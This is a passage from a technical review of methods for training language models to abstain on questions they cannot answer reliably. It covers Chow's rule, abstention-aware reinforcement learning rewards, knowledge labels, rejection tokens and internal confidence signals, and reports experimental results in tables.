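The first term falls as the model gives more weight to the correct label, and the second falls as it gives more weight to abstaining. Since 1 − c equals t, a higher answering threshold increases the incentive to abstain.

Minimising this loss reproduces Chow's rule. If label k is correct with probability ηₖ, the average loss is smallest when pₖ = ηₖ/(1 + t) for each ordinary label and pₙ₊₁ = t/(1 + t). Abstaining then has the highest score exactly when t is larger than every ηₖ. With t = 0.75, abstaining scores 0.43. The model therefore answers if its most likely label has a 90% chance of being correct, which scores 0.51, and abstains if that chance is 20%, which scores 0.11. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses a loss of the same form for systems that pass hard cases to a human expert, but replaces the fixed weight t with 1 if the expert labels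 the example correctly and 0 if not.

This calculation assumes that training reaches the exact minimum. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, prove bounds for the more realistic case in which training only comes close. A model near the minimum of the substitute loss must also be near the minimum of the original abstention loss. In their tests on three image datasets, no substitute loss was consistently best.

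This loss is awkward to apply to a language model, which has no fixed list of labels and can phrase the same answer in many ways. Reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty because the reward itself doesn't have to be smooth. If the model answers a question with probability a and abstains otherwise, its expected reward is a × [(1 + λ)q − λ]. The expected reward changes smoothly with a, and increases with a only if q is above the threshold. Training can therefore use the scores +1, 0 and −λ directly, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) does in a method called Reinforced Hesitation.

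### Rewarding the whole risk–coverage curve

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing λ during training. Its method, Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), trains the model to give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and bases the reward on the area under the risk–coverage curve. Whoever deploys the model then picks the confidence cut-off.

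The area depends on where the errors fall in the confidence ranking. Sort N responses from least to most confident, and let r be a response's position. An error at position r adds to the area in proportion to

α = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

With 100 responses, α is 0.01 for the least confident, about 0.69 for the fiftieth and about 5.2 for the most confident. A confident error counts for more because the model still answers that question at almost every cut-off.

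If the area were used directly as the reward, it would penalise errors but give nothing for correct answers. Luo and colleagues therefore give a correct answer +α and a wrong one −α, where α is larger for answers ranked as more confident. If an answer has probability q of being correct, its expected reward is (2q − 1)α, so a higher confidence rank raises the expected reward when q is above 50% and lowers it when q is below. Ranking a whole dataset at every training step would be too slow, so they rank a pool of 1,536 responses, 32 for each of 48 questions. They then use GRPO to compare the responses to each question, but leave out its usual division by the standard deviation.

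They compared RLSR with an accuracy-only reward and with RLCR, which also subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). This penalty is a proper scoring rule. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on a version of HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the training questions, one or both of the necessary paragraphs were missing.

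| Training | AURC, similar questions | Accuracy on the most confident 10% | Accuracy on the most confident 50% | AURC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.44 |
| Accuracy-only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.41 |

The model trained only for accuracy was no more accurate on its most confident tenth of answers than an untrained model, because it was confident about nearly everything. On questions that all three trained models got wrong, the accuracy-only model's average confidence was 98%, compared with 52% for RLSR. RLSR also had the lowest area after training on mathematics problems, and with a Llama model trained on HotPotQA.

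However, RLSR's stated confidence was less well calibrated than RLCR's. On the HotPotQA questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.24 for RLSR and 0.05 for RLCR. A user who only wants to select the best answers doesn't need calibrated confidences, as long as they rank the answers correctly. Confidences of 0.6 and 0.5 can rank two answers as well as 0.9 and 0.2.

Some of RLSR's advantage depends on how the researchers measured it. When they sampled answers with some randomness over five seeds, its lead over RLCR on HotPotQA shrank from 0.07 to 0.03. When they replaced the stated confidence with self-consistency, the share of eight responses to a question that agree with the model's main answer, the accuracy-only model reached 0.37 and RLSR 0.35. Much of what RLSR adds is thus a better confidence report from a single response, which a developer can largely match by sampling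 eight responses.

Luo and colleagues also tested the HotPotQA-trained models on medical exam questions, where each model was right 57% to 59% of the time. They used one set of questions to choose a cut-off that would raise accuracy to 75%, and another to check it. The accuracy-only model had no such cut-off. On the 1,273 test questions, RLCR answered 1.4% with 72% accuracy, and RLSR answered 3.0% with 79% accuracy. RLSR met the target, but it answered only about 38 questions, so the comparison with RLCR is based on a few dozen answers. A system that withholds 97% of its answers would also have limited use.

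Part of the problem is that the area averages over every coverage level, including ones no user wants. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards coverage at a chosen error rate. Its method finds the confidence cut-off that allows the most answers without exceeding that rate. Correct answers above the cut-off and wrong answers below it get a positive reward, while wrong answers above it and correct answers below it get a negative one. Rewards of both kinds grow in size with the distance from the cut-off. Training uses several error rates so that the confidence scores remain useful to people with different tolerances for error.

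### What Chow's rule assumes

A model has to estimate q before it can apply Chow's rule. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that Chow's solutions cover the case where the probabilities are fully known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the model in the 100-question example mistakes 10 of the harder questions for easier ones, its expected net score at λ = 3 falls from 24 to 2.

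A common way to estimate q is to sample several answers and measure how much their meanings vary. Phillips and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B often gave the same wrong answer in every sample, so this measure could not separate those errors from facts the model knew. Adding a classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations generally improved the choice of which questions to answer. They tested four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may fail differently.

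A single λ also penalizes all errors equally, although a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong film release date. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* allows for such differences by letting the cost of rejection depend on the input, but someone must then supply the costs. *Honesty over Accuracy* treats λ as a setting to tune by checking error and abstention rates on held-out questions. This finds a penalty that produces acceptable behaviour overall, but it gives little information about how much a particular error would harm a user.

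The rule describes the best policy, but training may not find it. For example, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that if every response in a group is an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the rewards equally and has no effect once GRPO subtracts the mean. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that coverage fell abruptly when abstentions scored −0.9 and errors −1, although under the rule a model should still answer whenever its chance of being correct is above 5%.

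## How can a model be taught which questions it does not know?

An abstention-aware reward gives a model no direct information about q. The model has to learn which questions to leave alone from the rewards and penalties for its own answers. Knowledge labels add a rough estimate of q for each training question, which developers produce and use in four steps:

1. Sample one or more answers to the question from the model.
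2. Compare each answer with the answer key.
3. Label the question unknown if too few answers are correct.
4. Train the model to abstain on unknown questions and to answer the rest.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used an early, simple method that checked one model answer per question. The training text gave the correct answer to each question, followed by "I am sure" if the model's own answer had matched it and "I am unsure" if not. The model therefore still learned the correct answers to questions it had got wrong, along with an expression of doubt. After training, it gives an answer and then states whether it is sure, so a user can discard the answers it is unsure of.

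They tested the method on early open models from the LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA declined 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. Because these sets contained no answerable questions, the figures don't measure how often the model also declined questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues saw this problem when they fine-tuned a newer Llama model on factual questions with a similar recipe, and it then abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems.

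Wei and colleagues call a question unknown only if all 256 of the model's sampled answers are wrong. If the training examples include written reasoning, they use one of the model's own responses whose reasoning ends in "I don't know" as the new reference answer. *TIAR* (2026) also describes treating a question as unknown only if no sampled answer is correct, so the rule is still in use.

### The number of samples sets the threshold

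Both recipes label a question unknown when no sampled answer is correct, so the label depends on the number of samples. If each of k answers is independently correct with probability q, the rule labels the question unknown with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The table gives this probability for the two recipes and for *REIN* (2026), a reinforcement learning method that uses 16 samples.

| Correctness probability q | 1 sample (R-Tuning) | 16 samples (REIN) | 256 samples (Wei and colleagues) |
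|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 (blind birthday guess) | 99.7% | 96% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 19% | about 0% |
| 50% | 50% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 90% | 10% | about 0% | about 0% |

A label based on one sample is noisy, because a question that the model gets right 90% of the time still has a one in ten chance of being labelled unknown. With 256 samples, the label is far more stable for most questions, but one correct sample is enough to make a question "known", so "unknown" means that the model almost never gets the answer right. A birthday guessed at random 256 times would count as known about half the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 256 random guesses would almost always include a correct one, so the rule could not detect ignorance.

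The none-correct rule is therefore much more lenient than Chow's rule. With a penalty of λ = 1, Chow's rule favors answering only when q is above 50%, but a question with a q of 1% usually gets at least one correct answer in 256 samples, so the none-correct rule doesn't label it unknown. To match Chow's rule, a developer could label a question unknown when the share of correct samples is below the answering threshold t. This requires enough samples to estimate q well. With a threshold of 50%, a question whose q is 60% would be mislabeled about 14% of the time with 16 samples, and less than 0.1% of the time with 256. But taking 256 samples for each of 10,000 training questions means generating 2.56 million answers before training starts.

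As with λ, the data does not determine the right cutoff. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on such labels can leave a model abstaining too often or still hallucinating.

### What happens to a lucky guess

Suppose the model's probability of answering a question correctly, q, is 0.1. If a correct answer scores +1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1, answering scores −0.8 on average. Abstaining is therefore the better policy, but about one answer in ten is correct and still reinforces guessing. If the question is labelled unknown and training uses Wei and colleagues' knowledge-labelled reward, every answer scores −1, even a correct one, and abstaining scores +1.

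GRPO reduces this difference because it removes differences in scale. In a group of eight responses to this question, with four answers and four abstentions, all four answers are wrong 66% of the time. The abstention-aware reward and the knowledge label then both give each answer an advantage of −1 and each abstention +1. The two signals differ only in the other 34% of such groups. If one of the four answers is correct, the abstention-aware reward gives it an advantage of +1.89, each wrong answer −1.13 and each abstention only +0.38, while the label still gives every answer −1 and every abstention +1.

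A knowledge label can remove the noise that lucky guesses add to training, but only if the cutoff classes the question as unknown. Wei and colleagues' rule would almost never class a question as unknown at q = 0.1. The questions it does label as unknown are those where lucky guesses hardly ever occur, and the plain abstention-aware reward already favours abstaining on them.

### Adding labels to the reward

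To test what the labels add, Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without them on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. The table shows percentages averaged over CRAG and three other question sets.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness score (correct − wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Accuracy-only with labels | 50.0 | 38.3 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
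| Abstention-aware | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Abstention-aware with labels | 42.1 | 18.9 | 39.0 | 23.2 |

Labels improved the score with the accuracy-only reward and slightly lowered it with the abstention-aware reward. GRPO's rescaling can explain much of this difference. On unknown questions, where correct responses are rare, labels provide the signal that the accuracy-only reward lacks, but they mostly duplicate the abstention-aware reward. Labels change the advantages under the abstention-aware reward only when a response is correct, and then they penalise that response.

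Wei and colleagues think the labels did not help because they became outdated during training. They label the questions once, before training, but the model changes as it learns. A model that gets better at reading the retrieved documents may start to correctly answer questions that it failed 256 times before, and the old labels then penalise it for doing so. The averages fit this explanation, since labels reduced correct answers by 2.3 percentage points and left wrong answers almost unchanged. The CRAG results fit less well, because wrong answers rose from 19.4% to 21.9%. A difference of about two points in the average score could also be due to chance.

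Newer methods update the labels for which questions the model knows during training. *KARL* (2026) estimates what the model knows from responses already sampled for reinforcement learning, so the dataset does not need to be labelled beforehand. *REIN* samples 16 responses to each question from the current model. If at least one is correct, it treats the question as known and penalises the model for abstaining.

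Fresh labels don't solve the problem of the cutoff. If the model answers all 16 times and q, its chance of being correct each time, is 0.1, there is an 81% chance that at least one response is correct. REIN's rule would then class abstention as unnecessary, although the model gets the question wrong nine times out of ten. This may be sensible if the developers want the model to learn to find the right answer more reliably. But when a user receives only one response, a correct response among 16 attempts would be a poor reason for the model to answer.

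### A rejection token in place of a label

Labeling whole questions as known or unknown is crude, because a model may know most of an answer but not one name or date in it. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that applies this distinction to each token (a word or piece of a word). SEAL adds a rejection token to the vocabulary and lets the model shift probability to it during supervised fine-tuning.

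Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to put all its probability on the next token of the reference answer. SEAL moves a share αₜ of that target to the rejection token:

αₜ = τ × (1 − p(yₜ)/pₘₐₓ)

Here p(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to the reference token, pₘₐₓ is the highest probability it gives to any token, and τ is a cap on αₜ, which Huang and colleagues set at 0.5. If the reference token is already the model's top choice, αₜ is zero and training proceeds as usual. Suppose the answer is "Neil Armstrong", but the model gives "Yuri" a probability of 40% and "Neil" 10%. Then αₜ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.375, so the target becomes 62.5% "Neil" and 37.5% rejection.

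With rₜ for the probability of the rejection token, the loss is

L = −Σ [(1 − αₜ) log p(yₜ) + αₜ log rₜ] − Σ_correct log(1 − rₜ)

The first sum runs over every token in the reference answer. The second covers only the tokens that the model predicts correctly, to discourage unnecessary rejection. Because αₜ depends on the model's current probabilities, the target changes as the model learns, so no label goes out of date. The cap always leaves at least half of the target on the reference token, so SEAL weakens the pressure to imitate unfamiliar facts but doesn't remove it.

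The ratio compares tokens rather than facts, so SEAL can also shift weight to rejection when a model knows the answer but gives the reference token a low probability because it would phrase the answer differently.

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues never let the model output the rejection token. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate answers as the model writes, and lowered the scores of candidates with a high probability of rejection. The results therefore measure accuracy, not abstention. The table averages accuracy over four sets of short factual questions.

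| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SEAL training, ordinary decoding | SEAL training and decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 33.6% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 32.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40.1% | 37.1% | 37.8% | 38.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made all three models less accurate. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training examples containing facts the models had not already learned, which encourage them to make things up. SEAL restored part of the lost accuracy in the two Mistral models and made Llama more accurate than it was before fine-tuning. About half of SEAL's gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from its decoding method, and some of that may be due to beam search itself, since the comparison models used simpler greedy decoding.

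Huang and colleagues also tested SEAL as a way to make a model abstain. If the model produces the rejection token, the system replaces the unfinished answer with "I am not sure". Raising the cap τ led to more abstentions on unknown questions but somewhat reduced accuracy on known ones. They report that SEAL beat R-Tuning on both measures at every setting they tried. In a separate test on 500 questions, the rejection token had a probability below 10% on 75% of the known questions and was among the three likeliest tokens on 78% of the unknown ones. The token's likelihood clearly distinguishes the two groups, but being among the top three isn't enough to make the model abstain.

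### Replacing correctness labels with the model's own confidence

All of these methods need correct answers to identify what the model doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that labels questions without checking whether the model's answers are correct. They sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This version ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons.

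Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, need only one answer per question. Their confidence measure is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer:

s = (1/m) Σ log p(tᵢ)

Here m is the number of tokens in the answer. They compute s once, before fine-tuning, then train each model to respond "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest values and to repeat its own answer to the rest. For comparison, they also train the same models with correctness labels, replacing each wrong answer with "I'm not sure".

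The comparison used six models and 700 test questions, and the confidence cutoff was adjusted so that both methods answered about the same share of the questions. Each error rate below is the share of answered questions that a separate language model judged to be wrong.

| Model | Errors before training | Errors, correctness labels | Errors, own confidence | Coverage, own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
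| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between the two methods on any model, but this doesn't establish that they work equally well. Qwen3-4B answered only about 63 of the 700 questions, so its error rate is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the researchers didn't formally test for equivalence. Because coverage is low, much of the improvement comes from answering only the easiest questions.

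The confidence method also depended on the labelled method, because the researchers chose the confidence cutoff to match the labelled model's coverage. A developer with no labelled questions could still rank questions by confidence but would not know the error rate at a given cutoff. A small labelled sample might be enough to choose a cutoff.

The method's biggest weakness is that it misses confident mistakes. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were wrong answers with confidence too high for the method to flag. This figure must come from a setting with much higher coverage than in the table, where wrong answers make up at most about 7% of all questions. On such items, the method trains the model to repeat its own error. Correctness labels catch these errors in the training set, but models trained on those labels had no measurable advantage on new questions, possibly because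 they could not tell a new confident mistake from a new correct answer.

### Does the model have a signal that it fails to use?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain on new questions only if something inside the model distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a signal in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used answerable questions, questions whose answers nobody knows, and questions about passages that lacked the necessary evidence.

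Before a model writes its first token, it computes a score for every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Cannot". A positive difference predicted that the model would answer, and a negative one that it would abstain. These predictions were correct in 97.6% of cases.

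An answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one in 81% of random pairs, averaged over models and datasets. The models therefore had some information about answerability. Yet the margin was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues attached adjustable gates to 72 to 87 preselected components in each model to find which ones affect this decision. These were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the gates open, and in another they pushed them closed. The components whose gates resisted the push made up about 5% of a typical model. The researchers classified these components as promoting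 either commitment (an attempt to answer) or abstention. The commitment components tended to be in earlier layers, and the researchers argue that the later abstention components are often too weak to reverse their effect.

Directly amplifying the outputs of the abstention components by a factor of up to 3 cut the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised the rate of abstaining on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. Amplifying the commitment components had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the components influence the decision whether to answer. But the models gained about as many errors of one kind as they lost of the other, which also happens when someone moves the threshold for answering.

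Removing the abstention components made the models answer more often, as expected. But removing the commitment components also made them answer more often, and it made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing the same number of random components did less damage. The "commitment" components therefore seem to carry information about answerability as well as pushing the model to answer.

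Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components' contributions to the margin. It correctly decided whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. A classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen components also reached only 69%, so training on labelled examples alone doesn't explain the improvement. This is the best evidence that the models' components contained information about answerability that their first-token scores did not fully use.

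However, these experiments cover only questions that nobody can answer or that can't be answered from the passage provided. They don't test wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a question about a birthday the model never learned. Asaria and colleagues' confidence measure is more relevant to those. In their six models, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 73% to 86% of random pairs, so confidence often gives some indication that a model is guessing. Neither study shows a usable signal for the mistakes a model makes with high confidence.

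## Which signal does better in reinforcement learning experiments?

The most direct test is to train the same model with each reward and compare the results. Wei and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GRPO and a small set of CRAG questions (656, according to *TIAR*, which reuses the set). The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain, so they could abstain under either reward.

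They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. NaturalQuestions (NQ) questions usually need one fact, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require combining several. The models answered with and without retrieved documents, which were up to 50 web pages per question for CRAG and Wikipedia passages for the others. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judged whether each answer matched the reference. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned both models with their version of R-Tuning, the supervised method based on knowledge labels. The table shows percentages averaged over the four sets, with coverage and selective accuracy calculated from those averages.

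| Model and setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | Accuracy-only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 100.0 | 36.7 |
| | Abstention-aware | 31.0 | 20.5 | 51.5 | 60.2 |
| | R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 53.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen, no documents | Accuracy-only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 99.2 | 28.8 |
| | Abstention-aware | 18.6 | 12.9 | 31.5 | 59.0 |
| | R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 21.1 | 46.4 |
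| Llama, with documents | Accuracy-only | 52.2 | 47.7 | 99.9 | 52.3 |
| | Abstention-aware | 44.4 | 18.8 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| | R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 88.9 | 45.1 |
| Qwen, with documents | Accuracy-only | 47.9 | 50.1 | 98.0 | 48.9 |
| | Abstention-aware | 37.6 | 14.6 | 52.2 | 72.0 |
| | R-Tuning | 37.7 | 35.6 | 73.3 | 51.4 |

Without documents, Llama's hallucination rate was 42.8 points lower with the abstention-aware reward than with the accuracy-only reward, but its accuracy was also 5.7 points lower. That is 7.5 errors avoided for each correct answer lost. For Qwen, the ratio was 5.8. With documents, it was 3.7 for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen, partly because the accuracy-only models already made fewer errors.

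Wei and colleagues rank the models by their truthfulness score, which is the average of the abstention-aware reward and so favours the model trained on that reward. But the result doesn't depend on this choice of score. Selective accuracy rose by 18 to 30 points, whereas abstaining at random would have left it unchanged. The abstention-aware model also comes out ahead even when the penalty for an error is small relative to the reward for a correct answer. For Llama without documents, the penalty only has to exceed 0.13 of that reward (5.7/42.8), and in the least favourable of the four settings, the threshold is 0.29.

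R-Tuning was less selective. Without documents, the R-Tuned Llama answered about as many questions as the abstention-aware one but got only 37% of them right, compared with 60%. The R-Tuned Qwen hallucinated slightly less than the abstention-aware Qwen (11.3% against 12.9%) but gave only about half as many correct answers. Its lower error rate came entirely from the three question sets it had not trained on, where it abstained on at least three-quarters of the questions. On CRAG, it was wrong on 21.9% of questions, compared with 8.7% for the abstention-aware Qwen.

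Even with the abstention-aware reward, both models gave more wrong answers than right ones on MuSiQue, the hardest set, with or without documents. Llama without documents got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong, so it would have earned a higher reward by abstaining on every question. The models had trained only on CRAG and may not have detected how much harder these questions were. Training did not make Llama abstain too often on school mathematics, however. It abstained on 2.7% of GSM8K problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

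### When the abstention-aware reward raises abstention

Wei and colleagues explain the difference by sorting GRPO's groups of responses into two types. "Pro-abstention" groups contain only errors and abstentions, while "anti-abstention" groups contain abstentions and at least one correct answer. With the abstention-aware reward, the share of abstentions rose during training in the first type and fell in the second. With the accuracy-only reward, pro-abstention groups give no signal, and the model soon stopped abstaining almost entirely.

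These names don't quite match the arithmetic. If a group of G responses contains c correct answers and w wrong ones, its mean reward is (c − w)/G. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever w is larger than c, even if the group contains a correct answer. The table gives the advantage of an abstention in a group of eight responses, three of which are abstentions.

| The other five responses | Abstention-aware | Accuracy-only |
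|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong | +1.29 | 0 |
| 1 correct, 4 wrong | +0.54 | −0.38 |
| 4 correct, 1 wrong | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| 5 correct | −1.29 | −1.29 |

The group with one correct and four wrong answers counts as anti-abstention, yet it makes abstaining more likely. It reinforces the correct answer even more, with an advantage of +1.98. The advantage of abstaining changes sign when half of the attempted answers are correct, which is the 50% threshold that Chow's rule gives for λ = 1. In effect, GRPO uses the other answers in the group to roughly estimate q.

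*TIAR* adds (w − c)/(w + c) to the advantage of each abstention to strengthen this effect. The extra term always has the same sign as the advantage, so it only increases the advantage's magnitude. On AbstentionBench, the method beat the plain abstention-aware reward on 17 of 31 datasets, measured by a score that penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions. With only one training run per method, this is weak evidence of an improvement.

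Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while training Llama on CRAG with documents. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 correspond to answering thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions respectively, and was wrong on 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%. They conclude that 0 is best because it gave the highest truthfulness score, but that score gives an abstention 0 points. If each abstention scored +0.5, the model trained at +0.5 would come first with 51.6, ahead of the model trained at 0 with 49.2. If each abstention scored −0.5, the model trained at 0 would beat the one trained at −0.5 by 25.2 to 23.1.

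*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives correct answers and abstentions the same reward of 1, with 0 for errors. This reward is binary but not accuracy-only. Its answering threshold is 100%, so a model could maximise it by never answering. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual question set, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, the smallest change in behaviour that raises the reward is to keep confident correct answers and replace the rest with abstentions. The model has no incentive to abandon reliably correct answers, or to prefer them to abstentions.

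### A separate model for each penalty

The abstention-aware reward in these comparisons has λ = 1. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a separate model for each of several penalties, because stating a penalty in the prompt rarely made existing models abstain. Its first experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles with a variant of GRPO. Each puzzle involves five to seven islanders, and the solver has to work out which of them always tell the truth and which always lie.

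The model trained with λ = 0 solved about 84% of the puzzles and almost never abstained. The λ = 1 model solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, but about 95% of the answers it gave were correct. At λ = 10, more than 99% of the answers given were correct. The models trained with penalties up to 10 abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. At λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and with Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

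| Penalty λ | Answering threshold | MATH coverage | MATH selective accuracy | MedMCQA coverage | MedMCQA selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.9% | 88.6% | 100.0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 65.6% | 95.8% | about 0.4% | not reported |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 avoided about six errors for each correct answer lost on MATH, but only 1.5 on MedMCQA. The ratio was also 1.5 when the researchers tested the medical models on MedQA, whose questions are much longer. The same penalty can therefore sacrifice more correct answers per error avoided in one subject than in another.

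At higher penalties, models lose more correct answers for each error they avoid. On MATH, raising λ from 5 to 10 removed 2.5 errors per 100 problems but also 19 correct answers, so the change is worthwhile only if avoiding one error matters more than keeping about 7.6 correct answers. When the researchers scored every MATH model under every penalty, the model trained for a given penalty ranked first in three of five cases and close to first in the other two. They selected the version of each model to keep based on the same problems they report results on, which probably raises all the models' scores slightly.

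The researchers tested whether the models abstained on the right questions by checking how the λ = 0 model did on questions the others usually declined. The λ = 1 model declined 154 MATH problems, and the λ = 0 model got 34% of its attempts at them right, compared with 88% on the whole set. On MedMCQA, the figures were 38% and 50%, so the medical model was much worse at picking out the questions it would get wrong. Both 34% and 38% are below the 50% threshold, so abstaining was the better choice on average. But it wasn't the better choice on every question. The λ = 10 model declined one logic puzzle on 72% of attempts, although the λ = 0 model solved it every time.

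The models' reasoning before abstaining suggests why this happens. In 26 of the 44 abstentions that the researchers examined, the reasoning mentioned time or effort, for example that the puzzle was "taking too long". In one case, the λ = 10 model followed the same steps as the λ = 0 model but stopped just before the solution. A penalty for errors can thus make a model stop working on a problem early, as well as abstain when it hasn't found the answer.

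### Passing on the questions a model declines

If a model abstains on questions that it or another model could answer, a second attempt may recover some of the lost accuracy. *Honesty over Accuracy* tests two ways to do this. In cascading, the question goes to the models trained with λ = 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0, in that order, until one answers. In self-cascading, one model retries the question until it answers or runs out of attempts. The table gives the results on MATH.

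| Method | Average attempts per problem | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 model alone | 1 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| λ = 1 model alone | 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| Cascade from λ = 10 to λ = 1 | 1.53 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| Cascade from λ = 10 to λ = 0 | 1.58 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Majority vote of 16 answers, λ = 0 model | 16 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% |

The cascade that stops at λ = 1 is the most useful of these for comparing the rewards. It solved as many problems as the accuracy-only model and made 40% fewer errors, but it needed about half an extra attempt per problem and four trained models. With the λ = 0 model added at the end, the cascade answered nearly every remaining problem, which added 1.4 correct answers and 3.1 wrong ones per 100 problems.

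Self-cascading with the λ = 1 model solved 90.3% of the MATH problems, using an average of 1.43 attempts per problem and at most 16. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the share solved from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. Errors also rose, because each new attempt is another chance to give a wrong answer. Repeated attempts should help most when the model abstained because it gave up early. They don't help when the model never saw the fact it needs, such as a person's birthday.

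### Small changes in the abstention reward

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on MedMCQA with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

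| Abstention reward | Answering threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

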